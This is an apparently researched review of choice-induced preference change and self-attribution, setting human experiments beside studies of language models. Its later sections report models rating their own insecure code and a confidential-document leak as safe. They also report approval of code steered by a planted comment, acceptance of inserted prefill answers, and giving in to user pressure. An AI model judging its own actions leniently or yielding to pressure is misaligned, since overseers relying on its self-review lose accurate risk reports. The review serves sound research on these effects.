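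Putting the choice last doesn't rule out every other explanation. Selinger and Tapp point out that choosing may make people think harder about the two items. Their next ranking would then contain less error, even though they liked the items as much as before, and only the group that chose before that ranking would benefit. In a simulation with moderate error, this added 0.01 places to the difference between the groups. In the extreme case, where the first ranking is random and choosing removes all error, it added more than five places. People may also remember what they chose and rank the items to match, without liking either any differently.

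### Choices that say nothing about liking

Another solution is to make the choice independent of the person's preference. Izuma and Murayama describe a 2010 experiment in which Sharot and colleagues had people choose between two holiday destinations that they were told appeared on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen showed strings of nonsense letters, so the choices couldn't reflect a liking for either place. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they believed they had chosen. When a computer made the choice for them, their ratings didn't change.

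Johansson and colleagues (2013) used choice blindness to make people believe they had picked a face they had rejected. When participants saw the same pairs again, they chose the originally rejected faces more often, and they later rated those faces as more attractive. The selection artefact should favour the face a person really picked, so it can't easily explain a shift towards the other one. Selection can still affect such an experiment if researchers exclude the switches that participants notice. People probably notice more often when their preference is strong, so the remaining cases would contain a larger share of weak preferences, which are easier to reverse.

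In a 2012 study, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues let people make real choices, but paired the items so that the choices were predictable. They took two items that a participant had rated equally, then paired one with a lower-rated item and the other with a higher-rated item. The participant would usually choose the first and reject the second, without ever comparing the two. As Izuma and Murayama note, the main analysis dropped the cases in which someone chose unexpectedly, which reintroduced some selection. Another analysis kept every case and labelled each item by the expected choice rather than the actual one. It also found a change in preference, but the labels were wrong whenever someone chose unexpectedly, which makes the size of the change hard to estimate.

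### How much change remains

Researchers compare these experiments using Cohen's d, which divides an average difference by the standard deviation. Izuma and Murayama combined four results from studies with an adequate control, including the two from Chen and Risen. They found a d of 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies of the classic kind had found a d of 0.61.

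*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that had removed the artefact, with 2,191 participants. It found a d of 0.40, which lies between the two earlier figures, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49 and no evidence that publication bias explained the result. The interval overlaps with the one from the four earlier results, so the two estimates are compatible, but the newer one deserves more weight because it draws on about ten times as many studies.

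Choosing does seem to change what people like, but only about two thirds as much as the classic experiments suggested. The effect may not occur for every kind of choice. In *Does Choice Change Preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granić (2021) ran a large pre-registered experiment on decisions under risk, where an option's outcome depends on chance, and found no support for the effect.

The classic measure is even less reliable for individuals. Izuma and Murayama estimated from one set of brain-imaging data that differences between people in the classic spread explain only about 28% of the differences in how much their preferences truly changed. Someone with a large spread may just have given careless first ratings.

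### The rule for experiments on models

A researcher could run Brehm's experiment on a language model by asking it to rate some options, choose between two with equal ratings, and rate them again. Sampling adds random error to the model's ratings and choices, much like the errors in the worked example. If the researcher sorts the options by the model's choice, the chosen one is likely to score higher the second time even if choosing it had no effect.

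Part of this problem is easier to solve with models because, unlike a person who remembers their earlier ratings, a model can rate the same option repeatedly in separate conversations with no record of its earlier answers. In the worked example, averaging ten independent first ratings for each item before matching the pairs reduces the artefact from 0.46 to 0.10, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.01. The researcher can also collect the second ratings before the model makes any choice, as Chen and Risen did with their control group.

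This artefact can affect a comparison sorted by the model's own choice, but not one in which the researcher assigns the choice at random. For example, the researcher could toss a coin to decide which option to prefill as the model's answer. The assigned option is then as likely as the other to be the one the model already liked better, so earlier liking can't create a gap between them on average. This works only if the researcher keeps every run. If they discard the runs in which the model objects to its assigned answer, the remaining runs will tend to be those in which it already favoured that answer, and the artefact will return.

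## Do models favour an option more once they have produced it?

When a user asks a model why it chose an option, the output is already in the conversation. If producing an option makes the model favour it more, even an accurate report of its present preference will be wrong about the preference it had before. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 tested for this by hiding a model's earlier answer, moving the same text from the user's turn to the model's, and having a model write essays. They found large shifts, but the cause is hard to identify because a model also reads whatever it has produced.

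### Hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two numbers was a city's latitude. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, got about three quarters of the questions right. After the model answered, a second prompt repeated the question and asked for a final answer. Sometimes this prompt included the model's first answer, and sometimes it showed "xx" instead, with a note that the answer had been replaced. Because the questions were factual, the study measured belief in an answer rather than a liking for it.

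The second prompt also described advice from another language model. The researchers had invented this adviser and set its answer and its stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser's answer could agree with the model's first answer, contradict it, or appear as "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting versions.

Kumaran and colleagues calculated Gemma's confidence from the scores it gave to "a" and "b" just after the words "My answer is:". They divided the scores by 3.3 before converting them to probabilities, so that the probabilities matched the share of correct answers as closely as possible. Gemma never stated its confidence, so the conversation contained no record of it. The researchers then tracked its confidence in its first answer, even if it switched to the other one.

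Averaged over all the versions, Gemma abandoned its first answer in 32.5% of runs when it couldn't see that answer and in 13.1% when it could. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is clearest in runs where the adviser's answer was "xx", which gave Gemma no new information about the city. In those runs, Gemma never switched when its own answer was visible, but when that answer was hidden as well, it switched on about one question in eight (a figure implied by the averages) and its confidence was almost unchanged.

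In the runs with both answers hidden, Gemma switched more often when it had been less confident at first, so its second answer still gave some indication of how strong its original leaning was. When the first answer was visible, Gemma kept an answer it had barely favoured as reliably as one it had been sure of, so its choices no longer indicated the strength of that leaning.

The selection artefact from the free-choice experiments is unlikely to explain this result. The model chose the answer that the researchers then tracked, and it probably favoured that answer already. But this was equally true whether the answer was visible or hidden, and the researchers decided which it would be without regard to what the answer was. The hidden runs therefore work like Chen and Risen's control group. In those runs, average confidence in the chosen answer differed by only 0.001 from its initial value,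 so there was very little artefact to remove. The researchers read the confidence from the same scores that produced the choice, and the rest was a random draw, so the choice added little information about what the model favoured.

This comparison doesn't isolate ownership, because only one kind of prompt contains an answer, and a model might repeat any answer it sees. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking the model which of two numbers was even, an easier task that it always got right. In some runs they replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer in 74.5% of those runs, but abandoned its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, although the invented adviser may be responsible for some of those cases.

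Another possibility is that anything written in the prompt outweighs what the model learned in training. To test this, the researchers listed 400 made-up cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the earlier answer were both in the conversation. Gemma still switched less often when it could see its earlier answer (17.2% of runs) than when it could not (33.2%).

### Is it the author or the accuracy?

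In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. Seeing the answer no longer made a significant difference, as Gemma changed it in 33.2% of runs when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The researchers concluded that the model irrationally sticks to an answer only when the answer is its own.

However, the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a good reason to ignore its answer. Suppose a model is 60% confident in an option, and an independent source that is right 75% of the time chooses the same one. The model's confidence should then rise to 82%, because the odds increase from 1.5 to 4.5. A source of unknown accuracy would justify a smaller rise, or none.

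The model's first answer was drawn from the same 60% confidence, so seeing it again adds no independent evidence and should change nothing. A model that treated it as extra evidence would become more confident. Kumaran and colleagues suggest something close to this, that a visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it. A model could make this mistake about evidence without being attached to its answer.

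The main experiment shows that stated accuracy matters. When Gemma's own answer was hidden and an adviser whose accuracy was stated agreed with it, Gemma's confidence in that answer rose by about 0.17, close to the 0.21 rise from seeing its own answer. A fairer control would have attributed the visible answer to another model that was right as often as Gemma. Without that control, the experiment shows that the words around an answer can cancel the effect of seeing it, but not whether the wording about the author or the wording about accuracy was responsible.

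Kumaran and colleagues found the same bias in a larger Gemma model, in GPT-4o and in o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. When the adviser's answer was hidden, GPT-4o switched in 35.2% of runs if it couldn't see its own answer and in 0.7% if it could. But advice that contradicted its answer usually overcame this bias. GPT-4o then switched in 83.8% of runs with its own answer in view and in 87.9% with it hidden.

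Gemma also gave contradictory advice too much weight. When its own answer was hidden, its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify. Even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, which makes the advice uninformative, Gemma followed it more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. The text of an answer therefore changed Gemma's choice even though Gemma had been told that someone else wrote it and that it was worthless as evidence.

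### The same code in a different turn

The latitude experiment compared an answer with no answer. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept the text the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. Their motivation was practical, since programmers often ask a model whether code it wrote is correct or safe.

Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated pieces of code and other actions, usually on a ten-point scale. In the neutral version, the user presented the code in a new conversation as a proposed change to a program. In another, the same code appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. The researchers also had models write the code and rate it within a single reply. They define "self-attribution bias" as a tendency to rate an action more favourably when the layout of the conversation makes it look like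 the model's own. A model can show this bias without claiming anything.

Khullar and colleagues also varied the neutral prompt. For the same insecure code, they told the model that it had written the code, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. A model's average ratings under these three conditions typically differed by at most half a point on the ten-point scale. Its risk ratings fell much further when the code appeared in its own earlier turn.

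One of several measures of the effect is how well models can tell working code from broken code. Models wrote and rated solutions to real programming problems, and tests determined which solutions worked. The AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen working solution above a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when its own code came from the user, 0.92 when the code was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one reply. Ratings of broken code rose more than ratings of working code.

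In one of the safety tests, a planted comment in a program's files had steered the model towards insecure code. The model was five times as likely to approve that code when the code appeared as its own work. Individual ratings sometimes reversed completely. In a simulation that allowed Claude Opus 4 to leak confidential documents by email, it sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the neutral version and 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals towards greater caution were five to ten times less common.

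### Why saying "you wrote this" does so little

Whether code appears in the assistant's turn or the user's turn has more effect than a user's statement that the model wrote it, which may be false. The way chat models are trained would explain this, though Khullar and colleagues didn't test it directly. Developers train a chat model on conversations in which the assistant's turns all belong to one speaker, and the model has to continue as that speaker. If the code is in the assistant's turn, a reply that calls it dangerous has the speaker condemning its own work. The same reply is an ordinary code review if the code is in the user's turn, whatever the user says about who wrote it. Khullar and colleagues offer a similar explanation, suggesting that having generated the code acts as a commitment that biases the later judgement.

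But the layout isn't enough by itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, its score was 0.99 even if the code appeared in Claude's own turn. Across pairs of models, the shift was largest when a model rated code it had written. In a test with essays the models had not written, seven of the ten models became harsher on average when an essay appeared as their own. The changes ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B.

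The effect depends on the real author, even though a turn the model wrote and a pasted copy of it look identical to the model. If GPT-5 treats its own code differently from Claude's in the same position, it must be responding to something in the code, such as how closely the code resembles what GPT-5 would write.

The large shift seems to require both code that resembles the model's own and a conversation that places it in the model's turn. Familiarity can't fully explain the shift, since the code was just as familiar when it came from the user. A failure to recognise its own mistakes can't fully explain it either, because GPT-5 gave its broken code low ratings in the neutral version. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way, but they leave the mechanism to future research. The amount of reasoning a model did before rating made no consistent difference.

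These results don't necessarily conflict with the latitude experiment, in which a statement about the author apparently removed the effect. In that experiment, Kumaran and colleagues took an answer that the model would otherwise have treated as its own and credited it to another model, whereas Khullar and colleagues relabelled code in the user's message. Telling a model who wrote a text may be more effective at stopping it from treating the text as its own than at making it do so. The remark about unknown accuracy could also explain the difference, so the two studies don't settle which explanation is right.

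Comparing ratings of identical code removes most of the selection problem, because the model's choice of what to write is the same in both versions. Some other tests are less reliable. In simulated computer tasks, models sometimes refused to accept that they had taken a harmful action, or replaced it with a safer one, and the researchers excluded those runs. The models probably considered the action most dangerous in these cases, so excluding those runs would make models look more lenient towards themselves than they are.

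In a multiple-choice test, the model rated every option, chose one, and then rated them all again. This is Brehm's free-choice design, so the artefact alone could raise the chosen option's rating. Comparing the rise across conversation layouts would largely cancel the artefact, because the model makes its own choice in every layout. The bias was weaker and less consistent in these question-and-answer tests than in the coding tests, which are the study's best evidence.

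### Essays for and against Putin

Bem and McConnell's essay study used a design called induced compliance, in which participants write in favour of a position they don't hold and then report their opinion. Dissonance theory and self-perception theory both predict that participants' opinions will move towards the essay's position if they feel they chose to write it. Both predict a smaller shift if someone ordered them to write it, because the order explains why they did.

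Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted this design for GPT-4o. They asked it to write an essay of about 600 words presenting Vladimir Putin as a good leader or a bad one, or, as a control, an essay on the normal distribution. They then told it that an unrelated task would follow, and asked it to disregard the essay and rate Putin from its general knowledge. It answered four questions on seven-point scales, each in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating couldn't influence the next.

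In the main study, the researchers told GPT-4o in half the prompts that it could freely choose which kind of essay to write, but that they already had enough of one kind and needed the other. In the other half, they ordered it to write a particular kind. The table gives the average rating in each of the six conditions, in standard deviations from the overall average. Each condition had 150 runs.

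| | Ordered to write | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| After an essay for Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| After an unrelated essay | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| After an essay against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| The same gap as Cohen's d | 3.23 | 4.18 |

The essays had a very large effect even when GPT-4o had no choice about which to write. The gap was then three quarters as large as under free choice. Offering a choice strengthened the effect of both essays by similar amounts, 0.29 for the favourable essay and 0.27 for the critical one, each compared with its own control group.

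Lehr and colleagues note that effects of this size don't occur in research on people. But Cohen's d depends on the variation within each group, and 150 runs of one model with the same prompt will usually vary less than 150 people with different backgrounds and opinions. A large d here means that the groups barely overlap, but the essays may not have changed GPT-4o's ratings more than an essay would change a person's opinion.

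The researchers recognised that the essay might simply act as context, because a favourable rating is a more likely continuation after 600 words of praise for Putin. They argued that this effect shouldn't depend on whether the model had a choice, and before seeing the results they predicted that offering one would make no difference. When it did make a difference, they concluded that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, but denied that this implies consciousness.

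The argument depends on the two prompts differing only in the offer of a choice, but they differ in other ways. The free-choice prompt mentions both kinds of essay and explains why the researchers need one of them. The other says that GPT-4o "must" write a particular essay and adds "I insist". A demanding user might, for example, make the model more guarded in its later ratings, which would also be a context effect. To check whether free choice had produced better essays, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate each essay's quality and its attitude to Putin. Adjusting for those ratings left the effect of choice almost unchanged, but it does not control for the differences between the prompts.

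The researchers also discarded and reran conversations in which GPT-4o refused part of the task, such as writing the requested essay. If it refused more often in one condition than in another, the remaining conversations would not be fully comparable. But refusals were rare, so this is unlikely to explain much of the result.

Even if the offer of a choice really did affect GPT-4o's ratings, that wouldn't show that its preference had changed. Someone who reads that a stranger volunteered to write in praise of Putin will probably think that the stranger likes him, and will be less sure if the stranger was ordered to write it. GPT-4o could draw the same conclusion about the assistant in the transcript and give ratings to match. Researchers could test this by showing the transcript to a different model and asking it to predict the writer's ratings. If its predictions shifted with the offer of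 a choice as much as GPT-4o's ratings did, there would be no reason to think that GPT-4o had used anything beyond the transcript. Nisbett and Wilson applied the same standard to people's explanations of their own judgements.

### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that any dissonance explanation requires the model to distinguish text it wrote from text it was given. They repeated the first, smaller study by Lehr and colleagues, which had no ordered condition, and added a version in which the user supplied the essay. They ran the study on the ChatGPT website, through OpenAI's API, and as a single block of text with each part labelled by author. In every version, GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay's position, whether the model or the user had written it.

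This result shows that an essay can change the ratings even when the model didn't write it. The model's own essay could still have more influence than one supplied by the user. The experiment also didn't compare free choice with orders, so it doesn't test the claim that Lehr and colleagues considered most important.

Cummins and colleagues also argue more generally that it is a mistake to treat "context" as a rival to other explanations, because everything a model does in a conversation depends on its context. Even something like a sense of self, if GPT-4o has one, would have to operate on the text in its context. They add that small, arbitrary changes in wording can greatly alter a model's output, and that Lehr and colleagues gave no evidence that the offer of a choice was more than such a change. This is a strong objection to an experiment with one pair of prompts. The obvious remedy is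 to write many versions of both prompts and test whether the difference persists, as careful studies of preference do with their questions.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) rejected the charge that they had treated the model as human, pointing out that they had described GPT-4o as mimicking dissonance. They also presented new data that they say "invalidate" their critics' claim about the evidence. Data could answer the objection about authorship by showing that an essay shifts the ratings more when GPT-4o wrote it than when the user supplied the same text. Answering the separate objection about wording would require comparing a prompt that offers GPT-4o a choice with one that gives it an order but is otherwise identical.

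The human result that the experiment was modelled on is also in doubt. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, ran a version of the classic experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Participants wrote either an essay against their own opinion, with a lot of choice or little choice about doing so, or a neutral essay. The attitudes of the two groups that argued against their own opinion did not differ significantly, but writing such an essay did affect attitudes compared with writing a neutral one.

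With almost 5,000 participants, the replication would probably have detected a large effect of choice, though it doesn't rule out a smaller one. GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice therefore resembles the textbook account of human behaviour more closely than it resembles how people behaved in this replication. GPT-4o may have learned the textbook pattern from its training data, which very likely included descriptions of dissonance experiments, and the free-choice prompt closely follows the usual instructions for them. The GPT-4o experiment can't distinguish a general habit of responding to choice from familiarity with this procedure.

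The studies of Gemma, GPT-5 and GPT-4o all used models from 2025 or earlier. *Confident but Conflicted* (Lerman, 2026) includes a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, and uses the term "cognitive dissonance", but it doesn't test whether writing something makes a model favour it. After models had taken a position on one of twelve health claims, Lerman gave them evidence against that position, varying the quality of the evidence and the authority of its source. This is closer to the contradictory advice that Kumaran and colleagues gave than to the Putin essays.

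### Text, authorship and free choice

An output could make a model favour an option in three ways. The text could have an effect regardless of who wrote it. The model could give the text more weight in response to cues that it wrote the text itself, and still more in response to cues that it did so freely. Most of the comparisons involve more than one of these effects.

| Comparison | Effects that could produce a difference |
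|---|---|
| Own first answer visible or hidden (Kumaran and colleagues) | Text and authorship |
| Same code in the model's turn or the user's (Khullar and colleagues) | Authorship, and any other effect of the layout |
| Own essay for or against, under orders (Lehr and colleagues) | Text and authorship |
| User's essay for or against (Cummins and colleagues) | Text |
| Own essay, with a free choice or under orders (Lehr and colleagues) | Free choice, and the other differences in wording |

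The evidence is strongest for an effect of text. This effect appears when a user supplies the essay and when Gemma follows an adviser that is no better than chance. The best evidence for an effect of authorship comes from the coding tests, because the code was identical in both versions and the shift was largest when the rater was the real author. The evidence for an effect of free choice comes from one model and one pair of prompts.

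If the effects simply add up, the Putin ratings give a rough idea of their relative sizes. On average, an essay moved the ratings by half the gap between the two essay groups. When GPT-4o was ordered to write a particular essay, this was 0.88 standard deviations, which combines the effects of text and authorship. The free-choice prompt added 0.28, which combines the effects of choice and the other changes in wording. To separate text from authorship within the 0.88, researchers would have to give GPT-4o the same essays in the user's turn, with the same orders and questions.

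If a model favours an answer more simply because it appears in the conversation, the same will happen with an answer that an experimenter inserted. If the increase depends on authorship, it will happen with an inserted answer only if the model treats that answer as its own. In both cases, a rating that the model gives after answering will overstate how much it favoured the answer beforehand.

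## Do models notice when an answer credited to them is not theirs?

An experimenter can insert an answer the model didn't write into its turn, or tell the model that it gave such an answer. If the model had favored a different answer but still explains why it preferred this one, its explanation can't describe a preference it already had. Psychologists first tried this on people, using photographs and a card trick.

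### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times per person, he secretly handed over the other photograph instead. Participants objected immediately to only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Including suspicions they reported in a later interview, the figure was no more than 26%. People noticed more often when they could take as long as they liked to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike.

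Most participants then explained a choice they hadn't made. These explanations were as long, detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some mentioned features that only the face they had been handed had, so they can't have described the original decision. Others fitted only the face they had chosen, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people invent their explanations of real choices in the same way. The similarity alone doesn't establish this, because a true explanation could sound like an invented one.

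People can also notice a swap without objecting to it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version of the experiment, in which 41 people chose between colour photographs and then saw either their choice or the other picture for five seconds. They objected to 56% of the 328 swaps. After the researchers revealed the trick and asked which pairs they had swapped, participants correctly identified 84%. Of the ten people who had never objected, nine said they had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for liking pictures they hadn't picked.

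The 84% may overstate what people noticed at the time. Someone who knows about the trick can look at a pair again, work out which picture they would have chosen, and compare it with the one they remember explaining. The researchers also measured pupils, which widen with surprise, before anyone mentioned a trick, so this evidence doesn't depend on hindsight. Pupils widened more after unreported swaps than after genuine choices. True choice blindness is therefore probably rarer than the 2005 figures suggest, although sleight of hand with real photographs may also be more convincing than a swap on a screen.

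Wu tested whether the effect extends to text. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of chatbot replies. Four times per person, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and let the other 91% pass. But only 42 of the 200 explanations clearly drew on the rejected reply, so the clear cases of invented reasons make up about a fifth of the swaps. Another 69 drew on the reply the person had chosen, which was no longer on the screen, and 71 were too vague to classify ("Good response. I like it"). Nine people who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end, so the 91% measures how often people didn't object, not how often they failed to notice.

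### Telling a model that it chose the other reply

Wu gave fifteen models 200 pairs of the same kind. After each choice, the user calmly spoke as if the model had preferred the other reply, as in the DeepSeek-V3 pilot. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

All fifteen models did better than the people, but the models had an easier task. The participants could no longer see which reply they had picked, while the models' choices and reasons stayed in the conversation and only the user's statement was false. People would presumably object more often too if they had a written record of their choice.

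To find out how much the models relied on their written reasons, Wu repeated the test with a first turn that contained only the label of the chosen reply. Acceptance of the false statements rose significantly in four models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six models still caught nearly every false statement. According to the abstract's broader summary, removing the reasons makes blindness "surge from near-zero to over 50%" and detection depends on shallow text matching. That fits DeepSeek-R1, but eleven of the fifteen models showed no significant rise.

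Even the bare label fully records the choice. If the model's own turn contains "B" and the user says it chose A, the model only has to compare two letters to notice the mismatch. Anyone with the transcript could do the same, and the comparison would work equally well if the model had picked B at random.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. Nothing in the conversation or the network recorded a choice, and the model's later answers were spread across all ten. When the researchers let random sampling pick an option and put the result into the conversation, the model's later answers matched that option in about 99% of runs. When they wrote into the conversation that the secret choice was number 8, the model gave 8 a probability of about 99.9%. Because the model could name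 "its" choice almost perfectly even when a random draw or an experimenter had made it, success at naming a past choice is no evidence that a preference produced it.

Accepting a false statement also doesn't always mean that a model has lost track of its choice. In another of Wu's conditions, the user stated the model's choice correctly, then called the other reply much better and asked the model to reconsider. The thirteen models with usable data gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. Many of them had corrected a false statement about the same choices, so they could retrieve what they had said but abandoned it anyway. A model that accepts a false statement may likewise be going along with the user, as some of Grassi's participants did with the experimenter.

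### Are weak preferences easier to swap?

Grassi and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in each choice from 1 to 9. When a choice was swapped for one they hadn't made, each extra point of confidence raised their odds of objecting by about 48%. Confidence had a smaller effect on whether they could identify the swap afterwards, and that effect could be due to chance. Confidence may therefore affect people's willingness to speak up more than their ability to notice.

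Wu reports a similar pattern in models, which accepted the false statement more often when their first preference was "weak". Wu called a preference weak if it differed from the choice of the human raters who had labelled the data, and strong if it matched. These labels don't measure how firmly the model held the preference, because a model can disagree with the raters every time it is asked.

Wu's pattern has another possible explanation. Whenever a model disagreed with the raters, the user's false statement credited it with the reply the raters preferred. The model may have accepted the statement because that reply was better, or at least easier to defend. To separate this explanation from weak preference, an experimenter would need to measure the model's preference for each pair. If weak preference explains the pattern, a model that picks a reply 60% of the time should accept a swap more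 readily than one that picks it 99% of the time, among pairs where human raters agree with the model equally often.

### Claim rate, claim gap and balanced accuracy

Wang and colleagues inserted harmful actions into a conversation as though the model had taken them, let the model continue, and then asked whether it had produced the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. This may not show that Claude detected the insertions, because the researchers had no conversations in which Claude had taken such actions itself, and it might have disowned those too.

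Interpreting such a figure requires two rates. The claim rate is the share of outputs that a model says it intended or produced. Let C_own be the claim rate for the model's own outputs and C_ins the claim rate for outputs that an experimenter inserted. The claim gap is the difference,

claim gap = C_own − C_ins.

A model that can't tell the two kinds of output apart has a gap of zero, however often it claims or disowns them.

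Balanced accuracy, which Wang and colleagues use, is the average of two success rates: the share of its own outputs that the model claims, and the share of inserted outputs that it disowns. In symbols,

balanced accuracy = [C_own + (1 − C_ins)] / 2 = 1/2 + (claim gap) / 2.

A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, as does one that guesses. With ordinary accuracy, a model that labels every output as its own would score 90% if nine in ten outputs were its own.

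### An answer the model would hardly ever give

Wang and colleagues use the term "prefill awareness" for a model's ability to tell its own past output from inserted or altered text. To test it without harmful content, they needed questions whose answers wouldn't be determined by a model's safety training. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions about everyday tastes, such as whether mountains are better than beaches. Removing duplicates left about half, and the consistency filter described earlier kept only those that the model under test always answered the same way.

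For each remaining question, the researchers inserted text arguing for one of the two options as the start of the model's reasoning, as roughly the first 25 words of its reply, or as a complete earlier reply. In the first two cases the model continued the text, and in the third the user asked it for a final answer. The researchers then asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. It could answer only "me" or "not me", with no reasoning.

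Four of the eight models disowned inserted text more often than chance would explain, and the other four almost never disowned anything. Claude Opus 4.5 never disowned an unaltered answer (a false positive rate of 0%). But when the inserted text argued against its preference, it disowned only 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were. The table compares its best and worst results with three invented models.

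| | Claims its own outputs | Claims inserted outputs | Claim gap | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, complete reply inserted | 100% | 91% | 9 points | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, start of reasoning inserted | 100% | 65% | 35 points | 68% |
| Invented model that claims everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 50% |
| Invented model that disowns everything | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 50% |
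| Invented model that is wary of everything | 65% | 30% | 35 points | 68% |

The wary model has the same gap as Claude at its best, although it denies writing a third of its own answers. A study should therefore report both claim rates as well as the gap.

Claude accepted most of the inserted answers even though they contradicted a choice it had made seven times out of seven. It could have worked out its answer again and seen that it would almost never have written the inserted one. In most cases it either didn't do this or didn't treat the mismatch as a reason to say the text wasn't its own.

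In a variant of the test that let Claude reason before answering, Claude concluded in 2,322 cases that someone had tampered with the text, and another model classified its reasons. When the researchers had inserted reasoning, 97% of Claude's explanations mentioned the structure of the reply, mainly a visible block labelled as thinking. Claude rarely writes such a block when it answers a casual question, so a model that disowned every reply containing one would score well on this part of the test, regardless of what it knew about its preferences.

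When the researchers had inserted the opening words, 77% of Claude's explanations mentioned style, and 57% mentioned experiences or tastes that Claude doesn't have. For example, Claude disowned an inserted answer that expressed a definite preference for chewy gummies, saying that it can't taste anything and would normally have said so. It objected to the answer expressing any preference, and didn't consider which sweet it would have picked. For complete replies, half of the explanations pointed to a contradiction between the earlier reply and the later one, which any careful reader could find. The explanations may not reveal what led Claude to its verdict, since models often leave out what influenced them, but almost everything they mention is visible in the text.

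### Flagging an answer and returning to one's own

Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model's final answer moved away from the inserted one, which they call resistance. Across all the models, placements and directions of argument, the correlation between resistance and balanced accuracy in detection was only 0.08. A stronger correlation would be expected, because a model that identified the inserted text as foreign would presumably ignore it.

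Claude Opus 4.5 often followed text it disowned, or abandoned text without disowning it. When the researchers had inserted the opening words of its reply, it disowned the text but still followed it in 28% of cases, and abandoned it without disowning it in 12%. With a complete earlier reply, the second was more common. Claude disowned the reply but stuck to it in only 4% of cases, and in 28% it gave its usual answer and then said the earlier reply was also its own.

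The correlation of 0.08 compares averages, so detection and resistance could still be related within a single conversation. Claude's figures for inserted reasoning suggest that they are. It returned to its usual answer in about two thirds of the cases in which it disowned the text, and in fewer than 40% of the others. But Claude was asked about authorship only after it had answered. If the inserted text argues for beaches and the model then chooses mountains, the obvious contradiction gives it a reason to suspect tampering. Returning to its usual answer may therefore lead the model to disown the text, as well as the reverse.

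To find out what drives each response, the researchers varied the style and the argument separately. The model under test first wrote the inserted text itself when told to argue for a given option. Other models then rephrased the text, changing its style but keeping the argument. For Claude Opus 4.5, rephrasing multiplied the odds of disowning the text by 4.7, while arguing against its usual preference multiplied them by 1.7. Style also mattered more than the argument in the two other Claude models. For Gemini 3 Flash, however, arguing against its usual preference multiplied the odds by 3.7, and style had no detectable effect.

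In all eight models, resistance depended mostly on whether the argument was for or against the model's usual preference. Arguments against it multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32. Style had small and inconsistent effects.

The large effect of direction follows partly from how the researchers defined resistance. A model that ignores the inserted text and always gives its usual answer will count as resisting when the text argues for the other option, and as complying when the text argues for the model's usual one. It can produce this pattern without identifying who wrote the text. Resistance is therefore good evidence that a preference survived the insertion, but poor evidence that the model noticed it.

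The effect of style is similarly limited, because a model that recognises unfamiliar phrasing may be right that it didn't write an answer even if it would have picked the same option. Wang and colleagues studied only what the models wrote, so their results don't show whether anything inside the network compares a text with what the model was about to say.

### How the question is worded

Claim rates also depend on how the question is worded. In their standard question, Wang and colleagues explained that someone might have inserted text into the conversation. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 more plainly whether it had really written every word of its previous turns, its balanced accuracy fell for every placement and direction.

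By contrast, letting Claude reason before it answered raised balanced accuracy from 72% to 96% for inserted reasoning that opposed its preference, and from close to chance to about 70% for complete replies. A version of the question that listed signs of tampering, such as an unfamiliar voice or an unlikely opinion, also helped, even though it allowed no reasoning. The low figures under the standard question therefore understate what Claude can do. But the extra reasoning also gave Claude more opportunity to search the text for clues, so the gain doesn't show that it had better access to an earlier preference.

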